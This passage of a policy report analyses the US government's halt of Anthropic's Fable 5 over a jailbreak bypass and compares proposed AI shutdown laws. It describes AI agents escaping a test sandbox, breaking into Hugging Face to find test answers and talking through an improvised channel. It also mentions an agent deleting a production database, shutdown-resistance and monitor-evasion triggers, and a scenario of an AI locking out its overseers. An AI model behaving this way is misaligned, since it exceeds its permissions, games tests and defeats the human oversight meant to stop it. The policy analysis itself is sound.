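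When Anthropic is said to have refused a fix, officials were in effect asking it to withdraw Fable 5 while it worked on a repair, and Amodei declined. Anthropic could hardly have finished the repair that Friday afternoon, since it needed up to two and a half weeks to build and test the new classifier with the government. Like the order, a voluntary pause would have cut off Fable 5's users, but it would probably have spared the Glasswing partners and Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom might have helped with the repair.

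When Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would stay limited to approved US organisations. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a technique by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

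Amazon's technique would have received a mixed score. It was simple to use, and others could probably have discovered it, but according to Anthropic's evidence it gave attackers nothing new. A scale like this would have made officials and the company say which of these points they disagreed about, though it would not have ended the argument.

### How an "is informed" letter works

The Commerce Department regulates exports of sensitive technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It normally publishes new restrictions with an explanation, but an "is informed" letter goes privately to one company and takes effect at once. Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips or chip-making machines to particular Chinese buyers that might be helping to develop weapons. Just Security notes that public rules often follow. It calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented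 because the letter covered every foreigner instead of a few suspicious customers.

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and neither fits easily. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, covers military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick did not explain in the letter what military-intelligence use Fable 5 would serve, or why a rule about those countries should stop a British hospital or a Canadian programmer from using it. The second, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

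The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), signed by two House members from each party, questioned the use of both provisions. The signatories asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before the department controls an emerging technology, and if not, why it could skip that process. They also asked what would persuade the department to lift the restriction, and who would decide. One signatory, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

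By Kessler's account, the letter needed no interagency review, so Commerce could ban all foreign use of Fable 5 on its own. But an application to exempt one customer would normally have gone to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well. Anthropic had no hearing before the order took effect, and Commerce published no standard for the company to meet. The Italian authority that halted ChatGPT also acted without a hearing, but within two weeks it published its conditions for lifting the order.

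### Is using a hosted model an export?

Under the "deemed export" rule in US export law, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. The rule was written with things like blueprints and source code in mind. Whether it also covers a chatbot's users depends on what, if anything, Anthropic releases to them.

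The weights are the clearest case, and Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks export law suits them well. But Fable 5 is a hosted model, so a control on its weights would apply only to the foreign Anthropic employees who work with them directly.

The government could argue instead that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack tool might qualify. This theory could support a ban on certain answers that the filters did not already block, but it is a poor basis for stopping foreigners from using Fable 5 for harmless tasks such as translating a recipe. Lutnick's letter named the two models as the controlled items and did not mention particular answers.

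The letter seems to have treated access itself as an export, which the Harvard Law Review calls a considerable stretch. In 2016 the department wrote that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes recover the source code from it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of US technology. This suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover remote use.

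Commerce's best reply concerns *distillation*, in which a rival company asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This transfers some of the model's ability without anyone copying its weights, and Anthropic itself has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing it. The Harvard essay compares distillation to the laborious process of recovering source code from object code, which the rules don't cover. That comparison is open to challenge, because companies evidently find distillation worthwhile. Even so, the danger comes from users who send enormous numbers of questions, and Anthropic could limit them without cutting off everyone else.

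Legal commentators have doubted the order to varying degrees. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible at first sight but thought the facts were murky. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group on AI and the law, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech.

### The lawsuit and the costs

Anthropic chose to negotiate, as OpenAI had done in Italy, but one of its customers sued the government on 23 June. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its team includes Canadian programmers who work from Canada, so it would have lost some access even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion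 LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Legion described Fable 5 as "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). That was probably an exaggeration, because the model had been public for only three days when it went offline, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Legion's complaint that it would lose ground to competitors using other companies' best models was more believable. Legion dropped the case when access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Legion's lawyer, who said the case was about whether an agency can shut off AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question, so the case does not prevent the department from sending another company a similar letter.

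Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what the halt cost customers or Anthropic. Customers who could switch back to older models were less affected, and few businesses could have rebuilt their work around Fable 5 in three days. A halt of the same length a year after release would have been far more disruptive. The timing was bad for Anthropic, which had recently filed confidentially to go public and now had to convince investors that officials would not shut off its best product again.

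The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangers, was evaluating both models when it lost access. The order therefore interrupted independent testing that might have shown how serious the bypass was. In Europe, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that if others control infrastructure, they can unplug it, Nolan reported. Critics in Washington feared this reaction because the administration also wants other countries to buy American AI.

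The order still affected users after it ended. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When this happens, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8, so a programmer gets a weaker answer but knows why. The company published a figure for the attacks the classifier stops but none for the harmless requests it blocks, so nobody outside Anthropic can judge whether the repair was worthwhile, particularly if Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

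It is equally hard to say what the order's speed achieved. If a hostile group was using the bypass, as Semafor's sources suspected, the halt may have prevented attacks that the public might never hear of. If nobody was using it, asking Anthropic to build the classifier while Fable 5 stayed online would have produced the same repair without nineteen days of lost service.

### From voluntary access to approval

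OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic was negotiating. OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, it launched GPT-5.6 only for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news", and the company said it did not believe that such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

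No law required OpenAI to wait, but the company had just seen a competitor lose its best model overnight, and an official had told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the path in the June executive order.

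Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that officials now decide in secret which models companies may release, when, and to whom, though no law gives them this power. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he warns that a president could favour a company in which his family had invested. The R Street Institute, which usually wants much less regulation than Conner does, likewise described the Fable order as the mandatory approval that Trump's executive order had ruled out.

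"De facto licensing" is a fair description of the situation for the most capable models, though less powerful ones appear unaffected. In an ordinary licensing system, companies can read the criteria, apply, and usually appeal a refusal. Developers of models like Mythos face the delay and the risk of refusal without those protections. They may also have a reason to tell the government less about their safeguards, because reporting a weakness could bring another letter.

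Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the White House decided to keep it secret, according to De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. It was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* for the legal site Lawfare. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether participating companies can still share models with foreign governments. If they can't, the UK's AI Security Institute cannot test new American models before release.

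## The AI Kill Switch Act and other proposed shutdown powers

The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline under export rules written for other purposes, and it could do the same to another company's model. Several proposals would give the government an explicit power to halt AI models and set a procedure for using it. The best known is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced in July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop their own systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

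In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. Otherwise it lapses and he will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control the House and he will chair their caucus. Saxena (2026) reports in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* that Lieu also plans to release a broader bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year.

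### Who would need a switch

The U.S. House text of 13 July, ten days before the bill's introduction, covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also be offering the system to others through a hosted service or similar connection, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial services are exempt.

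It is unclear whether the revenue test covers new models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the test applies to each model separately, the bill would cover no model in its first calendar year, when outsiders know least about its dangers. If it applies to all of a company's large systems together, Anthropic would easily qualify through its older ones. The Secretary could settle the question, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that.

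The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency for civilian cyber defence. CISA's rules would require each company to be able to stop a system from answering, cut off its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down.

### What counts as an emergency

The Secretary may issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of four events counts, as long as it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", which means deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws:

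- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, which means pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions and getting hold of its own weights.

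Only the trigger for deaths and damage requires a minimum amount of harm. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes an incident in April in which an AI agent deleted a software company's entire production database while trying to fix a problem with login credentials. The company had not asked for this, and a production database is arguably a high-stakes setting, so the Secretary could call the incident a loss of control and order a halt. But the sensible remedy would be tighter permissions for agents rather than switching off the underlying model for all its users.

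The bill is also narrower than its supporters suggest. Its emergency power applies only after an incident has happened, although Lieu writes that the Secretary could act against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". The phrase "credible risk" appears only in the part about what the Secretary should consider when writing rules for companies. So the government could not use the emergency power in response to a warning alone, however serious, but could use it after a small accident.

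### From order to appeal

An order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill does not require the Secretary to try milder measures first, although Lieu describes the response as graduated, with a shutdown only when lesser measures would not be enough. The graduated steps, which start with *throttling* (slowing a system's answers or giving it less computing power), only have to be considered when the rules are written. A court would probably still ask why a lesser measure was not enough.

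The company must carry out the order as soon as practicable, keep the model's weights and activity records, and tell users how the order affects them. CISA would check compliance through audits or inspections. The Secretary must also explain the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so. None of these duties applied to Commerce's June letter.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. This rule helps the company by preventing an indefinite wait, but it also lets the Secretary refuse without giving reasons. A company that petitions just before the deadline could wait a week from the date of the order for a decision from the official who issued it.

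The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling, does not say when an order expires, and does not require the Secretary to state what would end it. A company that wins neither reconsideration nor a court case would have to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June.

Defying an order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The Secretary can impose these fines only after notice and a hearing, but a company would get no hearing before a shutdown. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the maximum daily fine is nearly 15 times that. A company that earns $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day and could in theory lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. The bill therefore lets the Attorney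 General go to court to enforce an order.

### The breach that prompted the bill

Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to have no internet access. According to Lieu, the agents escaped and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers to the test. The agents ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that was unreleased.

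Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service. On 27 June a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

This looks like a loss of control, since OpenAI never meant its agents to attack another company. But the bill excludes structured testing, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation". The Secretary could answer that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers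 "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The bill also may not apply to the unreleased model, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others.

Limiting the exclusion to conduct whose effects stay inside the test environment would remove much of the doubt. The bill's reporting deadline is also too long for a case like this. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and agents that can break into several companies could do a great deal in that time.

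OpenAI has since set itself a much shorter limit. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that when OpenAI's monitoring system raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the default when in doubt had been to let the test continue. A government order could hardly take effect within 30 minutes, which is a good argument for the bill's requirement that companies be able to stop their own systems, whatever one thinks of the emergency power.

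### A jailbreak found by an outsider

Suppose instead that a university researcher finds a prompt that makes a public chatbot write working attack code, and reports it to CISA. The Secretary could not issue an emergency order. Nobody has told the model to shut down, it has not hidden anything from a monitor, and no one has died or lost money. The researcher's experiments are also probably structured testing, which the bill excludes.

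The answer might change if criminals used the same prompt. A model that helps them rob a bank is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, which on a literal reading is a loss of control. But the model would be doing what its user asked, so a court might decide that Congress meant the phrase to cover only systems that escape human direction altogether. If the robbery caused $100 million in damage, the Secretary could rely on the damage trigger, though the company would argue that the criminals, not the model, had caused the loss.

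| Trigger | OpenAI's agents | The researcher's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting a shutdown instruction | No report of it | No |
| Ten deaths or $100 million in damage | No report of it | Only if an attacker does that much harm with it |
| Hiding from a monitor | Unclear; a monitoring tool did notice the agents | No |
| Loss of control | Probably, unless the testing exclusion applies | Not from the research; arguable after a real attack |

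In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors nevertheless say that the bill addresses the problems behind both the OpenAI breach and the halt of Fable 5. On the published facts, Amazon's work on Fable 5 closely resembles the researcher's, so the bill would not have authorised the June order. The unconfirmed report that a China-linked group had used the bypass might have changed that. The bill also would not stop Commerce from using export controls again, so officials who could not meet the bill's conditions could send another letter.

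### The FRONTIER Act

A rival bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would close that route. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the same week, drawing on their earlier Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill mostly concerns audits and transparency reports, but one section would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The restriction could cover all uses of the model, or only certain people, purposes or ways of accessing it.

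A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must be doing one of three things: giving help that is not publicly available with a weapon, including a cyber weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading human control. These thresholds are much higher than the Kill Switch bill's, but officials could act before the harm happened.

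The Secretary would give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary would have to say so in writing. Any order would have to describe the conduct that creates the risk and state what would end the restriction. The developer would have ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the application. At the hearing, the government would carry the burden of proof and have to hand over all the information it relied on.

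A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue it, the Secretary needs a final order with a written factual finding. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding. The government must publish final orders, with redactions, and send every order to Congress within three days. Disobeying an order can bring fines of $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation is wilful.

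The main weakness of this procedure is that no judge could review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until a final one replaced it. Fable 5 was offline for nineteen days, so the whole halt could have passed under this procedure without a judge looking at the evidence. The Kill Switch bill lets a company go to court at once, but officials need not give the company their reasons, so it would have much less to argue with.

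The bill would also become the only basis on which anyone in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other order that restricted a model for that reason. This provision responds more clearly to what happened in June than anything else in either bill, but officials could try to avoid it by citing a different danger. Commerce's letter to Anthropic, for example, cited rules on foreign military intelligence.

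The FRONTIER Act fits the OpenAI breach better than the Kill Switch bill, because it covers internal use of a model and its definition of catastrophic risk has no general exception for testing. Officials would still have to show that agents able to break into Hugging Face might soon cause damage on a far larger scale. For a jailbreak, they would have to show that the model gave attackers help they could not get elsewhere, the question that divided Anthropic and the government. The meaning of "elsewhere" could also be disputed, because a separate clause excludes information only if it is publicly accessible from sources other than general-purpose AI models.

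The bill's future depends partly on a separate dispute over state AI laws. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas, and Lieu says he would reject a federal standard that states cannot exceed. In November, Trahan published a summary of a version that would leave stronger state laws in place, but no bill text had followed by the end of the month.

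### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The European Union already has a permanent power to halt AI models. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to meet its duties under the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission could not enforce these provisions until 2 August 2026. Models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

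The Commission can first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any promises it offers legally binding. This is a formal version of the talks that ended the halt of Fable 5. Providers normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure, but the Commission can shorten or skip this period in urgent cases. A provider that defies the Commission can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

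Article 93 sets fewer conditions on its strongest measures than on a milder one. To demand that a provider reduce a risk, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" based on its own evaluation of the model. To order a restriction, withdrawal or recall, it need only meet the general condition that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The EU's general principle of proportionality also limits the Commission, and a company could ask the EU's courts to annul a decision. But the Act does not specify which dangers would lead to a withdrawal, and it sets no end date for one.

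National authorities have a separate power over AI systems, the finished products built on models. They can order corrective action, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days or less. Europe's AI rules therefore work in weeks, whereas its terrorist-content regulation works in hours. The slower process is better suited to a chatbot with a persistent design flaw than to one that is helping with an attack in progress.

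| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill in committee | Bill | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| What officials must establish | One of four incidents has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Chance to respond first | None | Yes, unless too urgent | Normally ten working days |
| Expiry | None | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | None |
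| Court review | At once | After the final order | Action to annul the decision |
| Maximum fine for defiance | $20 million a day | $10 million a day | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |

### Written findings, repair windows and outside assessors

The June order also led to proposals for narrower powers. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) proposes requiring officials to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before they suspend a widely used model. Congress's commerce and intelligence committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The time limit is meant to stop the government from using an open-ended halt as a bargaining chip.

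The Atlantic Council also recommends splitting the work between agencies. CAISI, the testing body within the Commerce Department, would assess models, and the export-control bureau could act only on a written CAISI finding. This requirement would have been a check on the bureau in June, when CAISI seems to have viewed Fable 5's safeguards more favourably than the order implied. But CAISI is short of money and has no confirmed director, so it would need to grow before an emergency power could depend on it.

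The weak point is the phrase "broad, ongoing harm", because officials who learned of a dangerous bypass before anyone had used it could not act until the attacks began. A standard of imminent harm, like the FRONTIER Act's, would still require a written finding but would let officials act before anyone was harmed. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the halt of Fable 5, though the 48-hour report might have, if members of Congress had found the evidence weak.

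When researchers find a flaw in a program, they usually tell the maker privately and give it time to release a repair before they publish. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado proposes treating jailbreaks the same way. Officials would give the company the details in confidence and set a deadline for a repair. If the repair failed, they could require extra safeguards on the dangerous function or restrict the model to vetted customers. They would turn to a full shutdown only after those steps, unless there was a credible risk of catastrophe.

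Maldonado points out that Mythos 5 came back with access limited to about 100 vetted institutions, which she takes as proof that narrower options existed. Her approach would probably have avoided the halt if Anthropic was right that the flaw was minor. But the model would have stayed available during the repair, which took Anthropic up to two and a half weeks. If the flaw really gave attackers something new, they would have had that long to use it. A graduated approach like hers therefore needs an early estimate of severity, which she proposes to get from a standard rating system for jailbreaks.

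Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a power to block models based on a third-party assessment. An independent assessor would address one of the main complaints about June, that the government did not share its technical evidence. It would also suit Anthropic, which has reason to prefer a technical judge to a political one.

The FRONTIER Act would similarly require the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation, which must tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. But the Secretary could issue an order without such a referral, so the organisation could not prevent an unjustified one. To protect companies from politically motivated orders, the law would have to require the organisation's agreement, perhaps with an exception for the first few days of an emergency.

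### Objections to a kill switch

Shutdown controls create a security risk, because a hacker who broke into a company's controls, or convincingly forged an order, could cut off a service that thousands of businesses use. The Kill Switch bill reduces this danger by leaving the controls with the company, so officials would have to send an order and could not shut down a system themselves. But it does not explicitly require companies to secure those controls or check that an order is genuine, so CISA would have to cover this in its rules.

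A shutdown switch built into the chips would be riskier. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation. Withholding authorisation could stop a model even if its operator refused to cooperate, but whoever controlled the authorisations could also stop anything else running on the chips.

Other critics doubt that a switch would work when it mattered. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario in which an AI changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it, then attacks air traffic control. Axios notes that large systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not shut them down. A company can still cut the power or the network to its machines, and the bill gives it a reason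 to practise doing so. But someone has to notice the problem first. In Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring, the monitor missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

A halt also harms businesses that did nothing wrong, a concern that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised about companies relying on a model DHS might shut down. Maldonado notes that, according to British lawmakers, hospitals were using Fable 5 when it disappeared. She expects careful customers to spread their work across several suppliers, which would make them somewhat less productive. Under the Kill Switch bill, the Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and may require companies to be able to move customers to an older model. The bill does not explicitly require the Secretary to weigh that risk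 before issuing an order, when it would matter most. A hospital would learn of the halt as soon as practicable, which could be after its software had stopped working.

Officials could also use the power against a company they dislike. The bill requires the Homeland Security Secretary to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but all three serve the same president. The triggers at least require an event that a court can examine, but hiding even a trivial "action" from a monitor is enough. The bill also exempts what companies submit from public-records laws, so outsiders would struggle to tell a sound order from a vindictive one.

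Lieu answers that the government has already shown it will act without a law. He criticises the June order as a "blunt trade instrument" with no defined thresholds or graduated options, and argues that an emergency is the wrong time to invent a procedure. This is a good reason to pass some law, but it would be a better reason to pass his bill if the bill also restricted the trade instrument, as the FRONTIER Act does.

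He compares the power to food, toy and car recalls, and says it would not slow development because companies could still build what they like. He also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. That requirement is the less disputed half of the bill, so the poll is little evidence of whether voters want a Cabinet secretary to decide when to use the capability. The recall comparison fits Maldonado's approach better than a shutdown, because in a car recall the maker usually repairs a known defect while most owners keep driving.

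### Models that nobody can recall

None of these powers can retrieve an open-weight model after its release. Lieu conceded in August that his bill does not cover such models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them "a difficult problem" but did not rule out including them in an alert system later.

The FRONTIER Act goes further, covering any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations, whatever its revenue and however it releases the model. An emergency order would normally extend to altered copies and to later models trained largely on the original's answers. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It would not bind a programmer in Berlin who had already downloaded the weights, so her copy would keep working. The EU's power to recall a model has the same limit.

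The useful time to intervene is therefore before publication, as Maldonado argues. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend a release before it happens. It also lists publishing a model's weights among the changes that can require a new risk report. A mistaken suspension at that point delays the developer unnecessarily, but nobody yet depends on the model, whereas a mistaken publication can't be undone.

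Open-weight models also weaken the case for halting hosted ones. If an attacker can get the same help from a downloaded Chinese model, switching off an American one pushes some users from a service that its developer can monitor and repair to one that nobody can. Maldonado would therefore require officials to show, before restricting a hosted US model, that the dangerous capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems. That rule makes sense for a jailbreak that helps with ordinary hacking, but less so when a model itself is out of control, as in the OpenAI breach, because the availability of similar models is no reason to leave that one running.

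## The costs of wrongful and late orders compared

An official who hears that a certain prompt turns a chatbot into a hacking tool can halt the model at once or spend a day checking the report. Halting first prevents a day of attacks if the report is right, but if it is wrong, the model's users needlessly lose access until somebody reverses the order. A platform that receives a complaint about a post faces the same choice on a smaller scale.

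### A rule for acting before checking

A simple rule compares the two losses. Acting before checking is worth it when

p × h × T > (1 − p) × q × c × D

- p is the chance that the order is warranted.
- h is the harm per hour that a warranted order prevents.
- T is the number of hours that checking takes.
- q is the chance that the check would catch a mistake.
- c is the cost per hour of a wrongful halt.
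- D is the time to reversal, in hours.

The left side is the harm that would probably occur during the check, and the right side is the likely harm from mistakes that the check would prevent. The right side includes q because mistakes that the check would miss happen whether or not the official waits. US courts weigh similar quantities in their balancing test for due process.

The rule assumes that the order stops all of the harm and that a check never clears something dangerous. It also assumes that harm and cost build up at a steady rate and share a common unit such as money, which is hard to accept when the harm is a death or the cost is a suppressed news report. Even a justified halt cuts off harmless users, so h has to mean the harm prevented minus their losses.

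Suppose the official is 70 percent sure that the order is warranted (p = 0.7), and the check takes a day (T = 24 hours) and would catch any mistake (q = 1). These inputs are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured them for a real order. If a mistaken halt lasts 18 days, as long as the Commerce Department's controls on Fable 5 did, D is 432 hours. The left side is then 16.8 × h and the right side is 129.6 × c, so acting first makes sense only if h is more than 7.7 times c. If the mistake lasts one day, the threshold falls to 0.43 times c.

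A wrongful halt might cost $1 million an hour. At that rate, if a mistaken halt would last 18 days, ordering one without first taking a day to check is justified only if the danger would cause at least $185 million of harm during that day. If a mistaken halt would last one day, the threshold is about $10 million.

The answer also depends heavily on p. The table shows how many times larger than c the harm per hour must be, again assuming a one-day check that catches every mistake. A week is the longest a company could wait for the Secretary's answer to its petition under the AI Kill Switch Act, and 45 days is the limit on a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act.

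| Chance that the order is warranted | Mistake lasts 1 day | 7 days | 18 days | 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 16 | 42 | 105 |
| 50% | 1 | 7 | 18 | 45 |
| 70% | 0.43 | 3 | 7.7 | 19 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.78 | 2 | 5 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

Officials can seldom become surer without checking, but they can largely control how long a mistake lasts. If they halt a model, start the check immediately and lift the halt as soon as the check fails to confirm the danger, D equals T. At 70 percent confidence, the harm per hour then needs to be only 0.43 times the hourly cost of the halt, however long the check takes. An agency can therefore justify a fast order much more easily if it also commits to reversing mistakes quickly.

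A very large danger can justify acting on weak evidence. Suppose a flaw, if real, would certainly cause $1 billion of damage within the day, and a wrongful halt costs $1 million an hour. If a wrongful halt would last 18 days, officials should order the halt before investigating further once they are more than 30 percent sure that the flaw is real. If it would last one day, 2.3 percent is enough.

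Under this rule, a less reliable check strengthens the case for acting first. If the check catches only half of all mistakes, the 7.7 falls to 3.9, and if it catches none, there is no point in waiting. Some officials who are supposed to review other countries' terrorist-content orders do not always open the file, so a longer deadline would add little accuracy there unless the review also improved.

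The share of sound warnings, p, is not fixed. If a platform or an agency acts on every warning without checking, people with bad motives send more of them, as the senders of false copyright notices have done, and p falls. It also depends on what counts as a good reason for an order. If a single working jailbreak were enough, almost any order against a hosted model would be warranted. Anthropic wrote on the day of the order that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading companies.

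### How fast posts lose their audience

The assumption that a post does harm at a steady rate fails for most posts. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites estimates that a post draws half of its reactions within 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and almost nine days on YouTube.

They then modelled how harmful posts spread, much as epidemiologists model an infection. Each post prompts a certain average number of further posts, which prompt others in turn. If that number is 0.75, one post leads to an average of four posts, counting itself. Deleting a post stops it from prompting more, and the model assumes that the platform also deletes the harmful posts it has already prompted, each after the same delay.

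Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to about 758,000 tweets from the second half of 2022. Some used the hashtag #climatescam, and the others used #americafirst or a close variant. A climate tweet typically led directly to 0.75 further posts, and a tweet in the other group to 0.44. In the model, deletion after 24 hours avoided 29 percent of the harm in the climate discussion and 13 percent in the other. The reduction was larger for climate because its chains were longer. Deleting a climate tweet after a day lowers the number of further posts it directly leads to only from 0.75 to about 0.65, but this shortens the average chain from 4 posts to 2.8.

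The same formula, with the same typical values, gives an estimate for each of the deadlines that lawmakers have chosen:

| Time from posting to deletion | Harm avoided, #climatescam | Harm avoided, #americafirst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (EU terrorist content) | 47% | 23% |
| 3 hours (India) | 41% | 19% |
| 24 hours (Germany's NetzDG) | 29% | 13% |
| 48 hours (US intimate images) | 26% | 12% |

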